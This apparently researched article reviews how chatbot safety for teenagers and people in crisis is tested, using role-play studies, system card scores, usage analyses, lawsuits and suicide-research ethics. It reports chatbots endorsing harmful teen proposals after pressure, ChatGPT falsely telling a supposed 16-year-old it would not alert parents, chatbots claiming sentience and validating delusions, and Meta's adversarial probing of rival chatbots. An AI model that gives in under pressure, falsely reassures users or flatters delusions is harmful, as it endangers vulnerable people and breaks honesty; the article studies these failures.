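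These ties would give the Institute a reason to go easy on OpenAI, yet it gave ChatGPT its worst rating and urged the company to keep teenagers off the product until the safeguards work. Common Sense Media's advocacy creates the opposite incentive. The group wrote the ballot measure, which called for age checks and independent safety audits, so evidence that ChatGPT's age checks fail helps its case. Either interest could influence which results the Institute emphasizes, but not how many alerts arrived.

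### Other tests with fictional patients

The results of these tests depend heavily on what the tester asks. In the study that found chatbots endorsing 19 of 60 dangerous or unwise proposals, Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, played three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes. Each teenager made two proposals to every chatbot:

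| Proposal | Chatbots that endorsed it |
|---|---|
| Stay in one's room for a month with no human contact | 9 of 10 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 of 10 |
| Join AI friends "in eternity" | 3 of 10 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 of 10 |
| Bring a knife to school | 1 of 10 |
| Try cocaine | 0 of 10 |

These add up to 20 rather than 19, a discrepancy in the paper. Nearly half come from the first proposal, by a depressed girl who had said that isolation eased her urges to self-harm. Agreeing with her is easier to defend than agreeing with a 14-year-old who wants to date a teacher. Without her proposal, the rate falls to about one in five.

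Clark meant "in eternity" as a euphemism for suicide, but it isn't clear that the three chatbots understood it that way. All ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, so they seem to have more trouble with hints.

Clark also praised the chatbots for being helpful and pressed each one to take a position. Several raised concerns at first but then gave in. The study is therefore better evidence of how chatbots behave under pressure than of how they first respond, though teenagers apply pressure too. Clark both played the teenagers and scored the replies, which leaves more room for bias than masked scoring would.

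Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues avoided that problem in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They adapted cases of suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use from medical teaching materials. One investigator played the adolescent in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, and two pediatricians scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

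The pediatricians judged 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants appropriate (83%), but only 10 of 45 with companion chatbots (22%). General assistants referred the adolescent to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, and companions did so in 11%. The pediatricians may have recognized companions by their style despite the masking, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Liao and colleagues found a similar gap with simulated users in 2026. The percentages are out of date because the testing took place by mid-2025 and developers have since replaced many of the models.

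Clinicians may be better than other testers at imitating the indirect hints that patients give. The company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, in which trained psychologists talk with a chatbot for 10 to 15 turns. It also built a test for eating disorders. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, six leading models generally handled explicit suicide risk well but did worse with subtle signs, especially of eating disorders, which a user may present as fitness or discipline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the suicide test.

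AI labs pay mpathic to help improve their models' behavior in this kind of conversation. Some of the companies it might criticize are therefore its clients, and it also benefits if labs believe they still have work to do.

However, other evidence supports its main finding. Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and reported that the chatbots had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but still failed to recognize other mental health conditions. Performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to the test report as quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

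AI developers also test chatbots by having adults pose as teenagers. Hundreds of contractors working for Meta created accounts with under-18 birth dates on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and sent them prompts about suicide, drugs and sex, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation. The project was still active in April 2026, and the three rival companies did not know about it. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that one round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, over ten times as many as the Youth AI Safety Institute's whole assessment.

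Meta called the work responsible and standard for the industry, and said it does not train its own models on the results, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. WIRED also saw a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders. The contractors often wrote prompts to provoke replies that a chatbot should refuse to give, so a failure rate from this project would not describe ordinary use. The project could still reveal serious faults, but rival companies can't fix their chatbots' faults if Meta keeps the results in a private spreadsheet.

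### What a tester cannot imitate

No child takes part in these tests, so researchers can usually run them without a full ethics review. Clark needed no approval, and Boston Children's Hospital exempted Brewster and colleagues' study. But the testers are adults guessing how a teenager would behave.

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) at the support service Crisis Text Line reviewed the evidence on chatbots and suicidal young people. They found that some researchers had tried to copy the way adolescents write, with relaxed language and hints spread over several messages, but that none had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots, so nobody can say how realistic the imitations are. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of questions about eating and appearance, acknowledges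 that its personas were fairly simple and that researchers wrote their messages.

The Youth AI Safety Institute says it draws on real conversations between children when it plans its tests. This should make the slang more convincing, but children may write differently to a friend than to a chatbot. The teenagers in the alert test were also unusually forthcoming, making explicit disclosures in the first few exchanges.

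Real teenagers have reasons to hold back that adult testers don't have. *Debate*, a paper on conversational AI and young people's mental health, warns that parental alerts could reduce trust and discourage teenagers from disclosing a crisis or seeking help again. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although alerts were on. The tester could record that false assurance but could not show what a teenager who believed it would do after a parent received an alert.

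Sometimes an alert could be dangerous. One of the Institute's four characters was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert on her account as a failure, as it did for the others, but a real alert might have gone to her father. Zuromski and colleagues note that research has not adequately addressed how a chatbot should recognize when involving a parent would put a young person at risk.

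Testers also cannot tell whether a good reply helps. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. No study has examined whether young people use the resources chatbots recommend. If they react as those adults did, the drop in hotline referrals after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens may matter less than the loss of questions about immediate danger, but only research with real teenagers could show this.

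## Records of real conversations, user surveys and case reports

Production data, meaning conversations that real users have had with a deployed system, include people whom few researchers would have recruited. If frightened 14-year-olds already use a product, for example, its developer can see how they write instead of guessing. Outsiders rarely see these conversations, so what the public knows about them comes mostly from developers, plus a small number of users who have shared their own.

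### How a conversation becomes a test

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests its model for these conversations. OpenAI starts with a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what a certain kind of sensitive conversation looks like and which replies it does and doesn't want. Outside mental health experts review the definitions. An automated system flags live conversations that seem to match, and clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's. OpenAI then trains the model toward the replies it wants and measures its performance again.

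Conversations that went badly are useful as test items. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult real examples because its earlier safety tests had become too easy to distinguish one model from the next (*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). Many of the test conversations are very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. This makes the test harder, because the new model has to recover from a conversation that is already going wrong.

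Tests like this use realistic wording but are deliberately unrepresentative, and they can overstate a new model's improvement. If two models each fail one hard conversation in ten, but mostly different ones, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI doesn't say how strongly its selection favors newer models, but some of the large gains it reports may come from this effect.

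### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported earlier that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

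OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. When cases are rare, a small change in a classifier's error rate can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users really show signs of suicidal intent, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% instead, it would make about 2,000 mistakes, and the total flagged would rise by more than 40% without any change in the users. These error rates are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish its own. It may also have corrected for such mistakes.

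There are also reasons to think the true number is higher. The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who merely hint at suicide. It is also weekly, so someone who is suicidal for two weeks in June is counted only in those weeks. The share of users who go through a crisis in a year must therefore be larger, perhaps much larger.

The estimate has no breakdown by age, although OpenAI already estimates which users are under 18 and could publish the same percentages for them. Errors in the age estimates would make these percentages less accurate, but the percentages would still help outsiders judge how many teenagers' conversations a safety test should include.

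### Did the replies improve?

OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut poor replies by 65% to 80%. The table compares OpenAI's three kinds of evidence.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in poor replies, live use | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
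| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' column looks less impressive than the others, but the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders, or GPT-4o may have been better than the August model in these conversations. OpenAI's published figures don't separate the two possibilities.

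OpenAI's headline figures for live use are relative, and it did not publish the rates before or after the change. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI counted a reply as "poor" if it did not fully comply with the company's taxonomy, so the count presumably includes minor faults as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI also trained the model on the same guides it used for grading. The fall is therefore good evidence that the model moved closer to OpenAI's idea of a good reply, but weaker evidence that people in crisis were better off.

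Besides improving the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began to route some sensitive conversations to safer models. It credits the fall in poor replies about suicide to the new safeguards and the improved model together. How much each contributed makes no difference to a user, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to build its own product on the model without those safeguards.

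The tests also kept changing. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance. In the November card, what appears to be the same model scored 69% on a test of the same name. OpenAI had warned that these new tests might evolve, so anyone comparing cards has to check that the older model's score is the same in both.

More than 170 clinicians contributed, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. Some wrote model answers or gave general advice instead of grading replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 replies and agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

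The agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is modest, and the company's description of it as "fair" seems about right. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. The 77% is not comparable to the 0.77 that clinicians reached when they graded VERA-MH conversations, because the 0.77 already subtracts agreement by chance.

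### Scores for users under 18

Until 2026, OpenAI's system cards did not separate teenagers from other users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update to the Sol and Luna models, gave OpenAI's first dedicated under-18 scores on August 6, 2026. The tests measure the models against stricter rules for teenagers on subjects such as dieting, sex and dangerous challenges. Those rules are based on four commitments in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage support from real people, avoid treating teenagers as adults or condescending to them, and set clear expectations.

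Here are the scores for the two new models and the one they replaced. Higher is better.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
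| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

Eating disorders had the lowest scores for all three models. Sol improved greatly but still fell short in about one in five of these test cases. Clinicians and outside testers have also found that chatbots miss eating disorders more often than explicit talk of suicide, so the weakness is probably real. But OpenAI chose some of its most challenging examples, including adversarial ones, and warns against using the scores to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The one-in-five figure is therefore not the chance that a teenager who asks ChatGPT about food will get a bad answer.

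In the card, OpenAI mentions gains on two subjects but says it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, even though the eating disorder score rose by 17 points. In a standard test comparing two percentages, a rise that large would be significant with about 50 test conversations per model. Either the eating disorder test is very small, or the statement about significance doesn't apply to it. OpenAI could clear this up by printing the number of conversations next to each score.

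It would also help to know whether teenagers wrote the examples. OpenAI says they derive from production data, but that data could come from adults. If OpenAI graded replies to adults' conversations by the rules for teenagers, the test would show whether the model applies those rules but not whether it can recognize how teenagers hint at an illness.

OpenAI runs the card's tests of disallowed content on the model without the safeguards that the product adds around it. Teenagers who use ChatGPT get those safeguards, including limits on sensitive content and parental controls, so the product may do better than the scores suggest. The scores are still useful to OpenAI, which needs to know how the model behaves if one of the safeguards fails.

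The scores count only replies that break OpenAI's rules, so the self-harm score could be nearly 99% even though some replies to teen accounts lacked crisis referrals, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found a few weeks later.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its new flagship model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted activities. OpenAI had made teen safety part of Astra's main post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. However, it tested Astra "with U18 protections in place", a condition it had not mentioned in August. The September card's comparison of Astra with Sol seems fair because both models appear to have had the same protections, but it would not be fair to compare Astra's scores with those in the August table.

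OpenAI has since made under-18 tests a regular part of its releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) both have a section on them.

### When live results and simulated tests disagree

The August card reports conflicting results that OpenAI had not reconciled when it published the card. In tests with simulated users who press the model over a long conversation about self-harm, 96.7% of the June model's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for the new model, Sol. The share of replies that broke the policy therefore tripled, and OpenAI calls the drop in compliance statistically significant. But when OpenAI tried Sol on live users, it did not observe an increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

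This could be because there were too few cases. A live experiment, or A/B test, gives some users the new model and others the old one, usually without asking them individually. In November 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged that its A/B tests were relatively small and that bad replies in sensitive situations were extremely rare, which left wide error bars. If each model in the August experiment received a million messages, 500 of those messages (0.05%, by OpenAI's earlier estimate) would show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the rate of bad replies to them doubled from 1% to 2%, the old model would give about five bad replies and the new one about ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

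Both results may also be correct, but for different conversations. The simulated users are adversarial and push a chatbot more persistently than most real people do. A model could get worse with the most persistent users and stay the same with everyone else. That would still be worrying if the most persistent users included the people most determined to harm themselves.

Safeguards may also hide the change. If the product moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model, the live experiment would partly measure the safer model's replies. Or the classifier that counts bad replies in live use may miss indirect conversations, the ones a model is most likely to mishandle.

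There is also some reason to doubt the June model's score. Its predecessor in May scored only 85.2% on the same test, so Sol's 90.1% is a drop from an unusually high score. OpenAI says that its simulated conversations have helped it improve its models. If it tuned the June model on conversations much like the test, that model's score may have risen more than its ability to help people, and Sol's lower score may partly reflect the loss of a gain that real users never saw.

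Test scores and live measurements had already conflicted in November 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on the mental health test, 88.3% against 94.4%, while early live measurements suggested a slight improvement with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored less than three points lower on the emotional reliance test, but live measurements showed an improvement with high confidence. In the second case the live result is more reliable, because such a small drop on the test could be due to chance.

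For Sol, the simulated result should carry more weight until OpenAI publishes the live numbers, because a significant decline on a test built for hard conversations is better evidence about them than an experiment of unknown size that found none. OpenAI could check most of these explanations by rerunning the simulated test with the safeguards on and reporting how many crisis conversations the live experiment contained. It promised to keep investigating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from July, also has a section on a method between simulated tests and live experiments, which forecasts changes in disallowed content by simulating deployment.

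### Usage analysis without reading the conversations

Developers can also study everyday use without looking for failures, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups that contain enough different users, so they can learn what people talk about without reading what any one person wrote.

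*How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, June 2025) used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, to study 131,484 conversations in which people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. These were 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude pushed back on the user in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, often for safety reasons. Users' language became slightly more positive by the end, which may be partly because they were saying thank you, and Anthropic did not claim a lasting benefit.

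In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could lead users to form a false picture of reality, make value judgments that were not their own, or take actions they might regret. They found severe potential for a distorted picture of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable were more common, at about 1 in 300.

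These are rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than others. A developer who relied on thumbs-up ratings to find its worst conversations would therefore tend to miss these, and training a model on those ratings might make such conversations more common.

A rule that hides small groups protects the privacy of people with unusual problems, but it can also keep researchers from seeing those problems. Both studies count conversations rather than people, so neither can show whether a lonely user became dependent months later.

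The lack of data on minors is a larger gap. Anthropic's percentages come from a service that doesn't allow children, and if the company discovers a child and closes the account, the record ends there. Minors are also missing from the large study of ChatGPT messages, so the best public data on everyday use can't show how often 15-year-olds ask a chatbot for emotional support, although OpenAI almost certainly has enough conversations to find out. Surveys fill part of the gap, but they depend on what teenagers remember and will admit to a pollster.

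### People who come forward

Some users describe their experiences to researchers or the public. They can explain why they turned to a chatbot and what happened afterwards, information that a company's logs usually don't contain. But people who come forward differ, sometimes enormously, from people who don't.

*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 137,154 posts by ChatGPT users on Reddit from December 2022 to November 2025. Emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, while OpenAI's own estimate of such use was 1.9%. The researchers argue that the frequency of use does not show the full scale of the impact.

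Both figures could be right, because one describes people who complained and the other describes use in general. If 1.9% of users were emotionally engaged and wrote 30.5% of the complaints, they would have been about 23 times as likely to complain as everyone else. That is believable for people who had just lost a version of the chatbot they were fond of. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of how common attachment is, but they show that a small group cared a great deal about a change that most users may hardly have noticed.

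Interviews and open-ended surveys give more detail. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, published in December 2025, Leah Ajmani and colleagues collected accounts from 53 people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. Many users had turned to AI because they could not reach a professional or did not want to burden friends and family. The experts stressed the importance of human contact. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should make a person in crisis readier to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, while reducing any intention to do harm.

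This suggests that it would be better to test whether a chatbot helps with a person's reasons for staying silent than whether it names a hotline. Someone who fears being a burden may need help with that fear before a phone number is useful. But all 53 participants were well enough afterwards to describe what had happened. The study is missing anyone who died or was still too ill to take part, so it cannot show how often such conversations end well.

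Two studies with 19 participants each show how much recruitment affects findings. Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed people in 2024 about using chatbots for their mental health, and most described good experiences, including better relationships and help with trauma. In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, whose participants had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group for people with such experiences. Neither study shows whether chatbots usually help or harm people.

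Moore and colleagues had the actual conversations, which most interview studies lack. Participants donated logs containing 391,562 messages, and the researchers labeled them for 28 features of the user's or the chatbot's behavior. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The team also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

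A lab could use that last result now by testing whether its model starts to claim feelings after several hundred messages. The logs cannot show that the chatbot caused the delusions, because there is no comparison with similar people who used a chatbot and stayed well. Someone who is becoming psychotic may also have longer conversations, so length could be a result of the illness as well as a cause.

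### Case reports and lawsuits

Doctors' case reports can include medical history that chat logs lack. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated the belief. She had also slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. One case cannot establish which factor mattered most, or whether she would have become ill without the chatbot, but the report still justifies a test in which a grieving, sleep-deprived user asks a chatbot to help reach someone who has died.

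Lawsuits reveal records that doctors and researchers would not normally see. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both counts are accurate, the case raises the question of what a product should do when a user has ignored the same advice dozens of times, which a test of single replies would miss.

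In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of contributing to deaths or serious psychological harm. Lawyers choose the strongest cases and the most damaging passages, and the company responds by selecting other passages. Many cases end before a court tests the evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' claims, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida.

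Even a complete set of complaints would not be enough to calculate a rate of harm. If more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide however well it replies, as some people do after calling a crisis line. Others may be alive because of a conversation that nobody reported, since people who were helped have no reason to file a complaint.

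## Studies in which vulnerable people take part

Researchers who exclude vulnerable people usually assume that taking part would endanger them. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Researchers can easily test part of this concern by checking whether questions about suicide make people more suicidal.

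### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers published from 2001 to 2013. None found a statistically significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. In one study, 1,172 high-school students answered a questionnaire about suicide, while 1,170 others answered no sensitive questions. Two days later, the first group reported less distress than the second.

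Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but the evidence for this is weaker. Several of the papers tested some form of help, not questions alone. In one, people who received a phone call a month after a suicide attempt were less likely to attempt suicide again, possibly because of the support they got on the phone. Another followed adolescents who had been in psychiatric hospitals and found that those who were most suicidal at the start improved the most, but people who join a study at their worst tend to improve regardless of what researchers ask them.

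Later reviews pooled the numbers. DeCou and Schumann's *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, combined 20 samples with 13,192 participants. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* gives their results for each outcome:

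| Outcome | Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Same people, before and after | 5,562 | No increase; small fall after interviews |
| Distress | People not exposed to suicide content | 3,430 | No increase |
| Suicidal thoughts | Same people, before and after | 3,699 | Small fall |
| Suicidal thoughts | People not exposed to suicide content | 7,398 | No difference |
| Suicide attempts | People not exposed to suicide content | 5,261 | Fewer reported attempts |

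Suicidal thoughts fell slightly over time, but no more than in people who had not seen or discussed suicide-related content, so the questions probably did not cause the fall. The result for attempts is more encouraging, but it comes from only four samples. The fall in suicidal thoughts was twice as large in adolescents as in adults, but the adolescent figure is based on only 89 people.

Ethics committees had approved every study in the analysis, so participants probably had safeguards that someone filling in an online form would not.

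A study can also find "no significant harm" but miss a modest increase. Allen Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine, summarized a screening trial in which 28.0% of patients who answered questions about suicide later felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in suicidal thoughts, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had and had not answered such questions. They found no significant effect on distress, self-injury or suicidal thoughts and behavior, but called for more trials with a low risk of bias.

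*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter responding to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out a suicide after someone takes part. That is true, but no study of suicidal people could meet that standard, and people who aren't in studies also die by suicide. The letter's better argument is that a study that can measure only suicidal thoughts, and not attempts or deaths, may produce too little knowledge to justify even a small risk.

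Evidence on younger children is recent. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 paper by Laura Hennefield and colleagues, who spent a year screening 192 children, average age 10, for suicidal thoughts. They screened children with a history of such thoughts weekly and the rest monthly, and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts in either group.

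This is reassuring for the 124 children in the weekly group, whose odds of reporting suicidal thoughts stayed almost flat. The result for the 68 lower-risk children is less certain. Their odds rose by an estimated 4% per survey week, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to a 9% increase. Over a year, that would compound to more than sevenfold if the 4% applied to each week, or about 1.6-fold if it applied to each monthly survey. The estimate is based on about a dozen positive answers at most, so the rise may be due to chance. Hennefield and colleagues avoided claiming that screening carries no risk.

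### Some participants do feel worse

An average can stay the same while some people improve and others get worse. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Suicidality rose during 16.4% of their 764 assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%, so the average hardly changed. Yet 44 of the women became more suicidal during at least one session.

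Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions to the phones of 82 suicidal adults four times a day for three weeks. Participants' mood ratings did not worsen on average, and 69% called the experience positive. But 22% said afterwards that the study had worsened their mood, and 18% that it had affected their suicidal thoughts. These reactions were more common among people with post-traumatic stress disorder or more severe depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

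Ethics committees therefore have some reason to worry most about the sickest participants. Kivelä and colleagues urged participants to contact them immediately if the study was affecting them badly. Nobody did, so they would have found no bad reactions if they had counted only complaints.

Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people from a study that sent participants similar questions for about six months after they left psychiatric hospitals. All 16 had been hospitalized because of a suicide attempt or crisis, and seven stopped answering before the study ended. Some said the questions had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts. Three attempted suicide during the study, but none of the 16 said the questions had led to a suicidal act.

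Most of this research is about asking people questions, which is only a small part of what a chatbot trial would expose them to. An ethics committee could reasonably accept a weekly question about suicidal thoughts and still refuse to let suicidal people spend a month talking to an untested model. Trials of digital treatments are more similar to a chatbot trial.

### How a smartphone trial monitored its participants

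In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, 80 adults used a therapy app for 12 weeks, some after a three-month wait. Coaches with bachelor's degrees helped by phone and text message. Participants used the app mostly on their own, as chatbot users do, although it was not a chatbot.

Jaroszewski and colleagues describe safeguards that began before anyone joined. Clinicians asked applicants about suicidal thoughts. If someone had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month, a clinician phoned within 24 hours to check that the person was safe and, if necessary, refer them to more intensive care. Everyone who joined named a friend or relative whom the team could contact in an emergency. Participants then answered four questions a week, and their answers determined what happened next:

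| Participant's answer | Response |
|---|---|
| Life feels empty or perhaps not worth living | The app showed crisis numbers and advice to seek help |
| Thoughts of suicide or death several times a week, or more serious thoughts or behavior | The app also alerted the coach and a clinician, who phoned within 24 hours |
| Symptoms "much worse" or "very much worse" than at the start | The app alerted the coach and a clinician, who followed up within 24 hours |
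| Symptoms that much worse for two weeks in a row | The lead investigator considered withdrawing the participant |

On the phone, the clinician asked the participant about plans, intent, access to means and past attempts. If the risk had risen, they wrote or reviewed a safety plan together, which sets out what to do and whom to contact in a crisis. The clinician could also refer the participant to more intensive care or an emergency room.

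Eleven participants triggered 12 alerts, ten of them for thoughts of death or suicide. Clinicians reached all but one person within hours and judged those they reached to be at low risk of attempting suicide soon. The person they couldn't reach was still using the app, so the team didn't call the emergency contact. The team withdrew that person from the study and emailed them resources and referrals.

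No participant reported a suicide attempt, but with only 80 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. More than a quarter of the expected answers were also missing, so the team may not have seen some of the weeks when participants were doing badly.

During the trial, 34 participants (42.5%) reported some thought of this kind, but 24 of them reported only feeling that life was empty or wondering whether it was worth living. A quarter of all participants had worse thoughts at some point during the trial than in the week before it. However, Jaroszewski and colleagues were comparing one week with the worst of at least 12, so someone whose thoughts varied from week to week would often look worse by this measure. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use the app could show whether it made anyone more suicidal.

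Participants who had attempted suicide had 11 times the odds of thinking about death or suicide several times in a week, compared with those who had not. Only eight participants had made an attempt, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 59. The finding is a good reason to monitor people with past attempts more closely, though it is a poor basis for predicting what any one of them will do.

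Jaroszewski and colleagues would now change one safeguard, the app's advice to anyone with even mild suicidal thoughts to go to an emergency room if they felt unsafe. Expert guidance now advises against suggesting an emergency room to everyone with suicidal thoughts, because it is unnecessary for many and may harm some. A clinician should decide whether to suggest it after talking to the person.

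Hudson and colleagues found that 36 youth depression trials reported monitoring risk. Of these, 12 referred at-risk participants to outside services and nine involved their own clinicians.

### Safeguards can change the results

Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, found 18 studies that recruited suicidal people to test online programs or phone apps. Only three excluded people because their risk was too high, so researchers can run such studies without turning away everyone in serious danger. But nine excluded people with psychosis, and six gave no information about their safety procedures.

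The studies that did describe their procedures made different choices about anonymity. A Danish trial required participants to give their own phone number and someone else's. If a participant was in imminent danger, the trial manager could use their national identity number to find them and send an ambulance or the police. In an Australian trial, participants could withhold their contact details. The website prompted anyone at high risk to contact a crisis service, and those who did not received an email reminder. The service could phone only those who had left a number.

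Bailey and colleagues then surveyed 15 of the investigators. Seven had trouble getting ethics approval, and some thought committees were too cautious or knew too little about suicide research. One pointed out that people were already visiting websites about suicide and that a study would give them more support than they usually got. Others avoided problems by talking to the committee early and designing the study around its concerns.

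None of the 15 attributed an adverse event to the program they were testing. This is somewhat reassuring, but they were judging their own programs, and only half of those invited replied.

Eleven of the 15 thought that their safety measures had affected the validity of their research. A phone call from a psychologist is itself a form of help, so people in the control group who receive one may improve, making the program seem less effective than it is. Participants may also play down their suicidal thoughts to avoid a call, which makes the data less accurate and leaves them with less protection.

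The same could happen in a chatbot trial. If a clinician phones everyone who becomes suicidal, the trial can measure how the chatbot affects people with a clinician on call, but most chatbot users don't have one. This limitation is acceptable for the sake of safety, as long as researchers report how many calls they made in each group.

### AI studies with people who may be at risk

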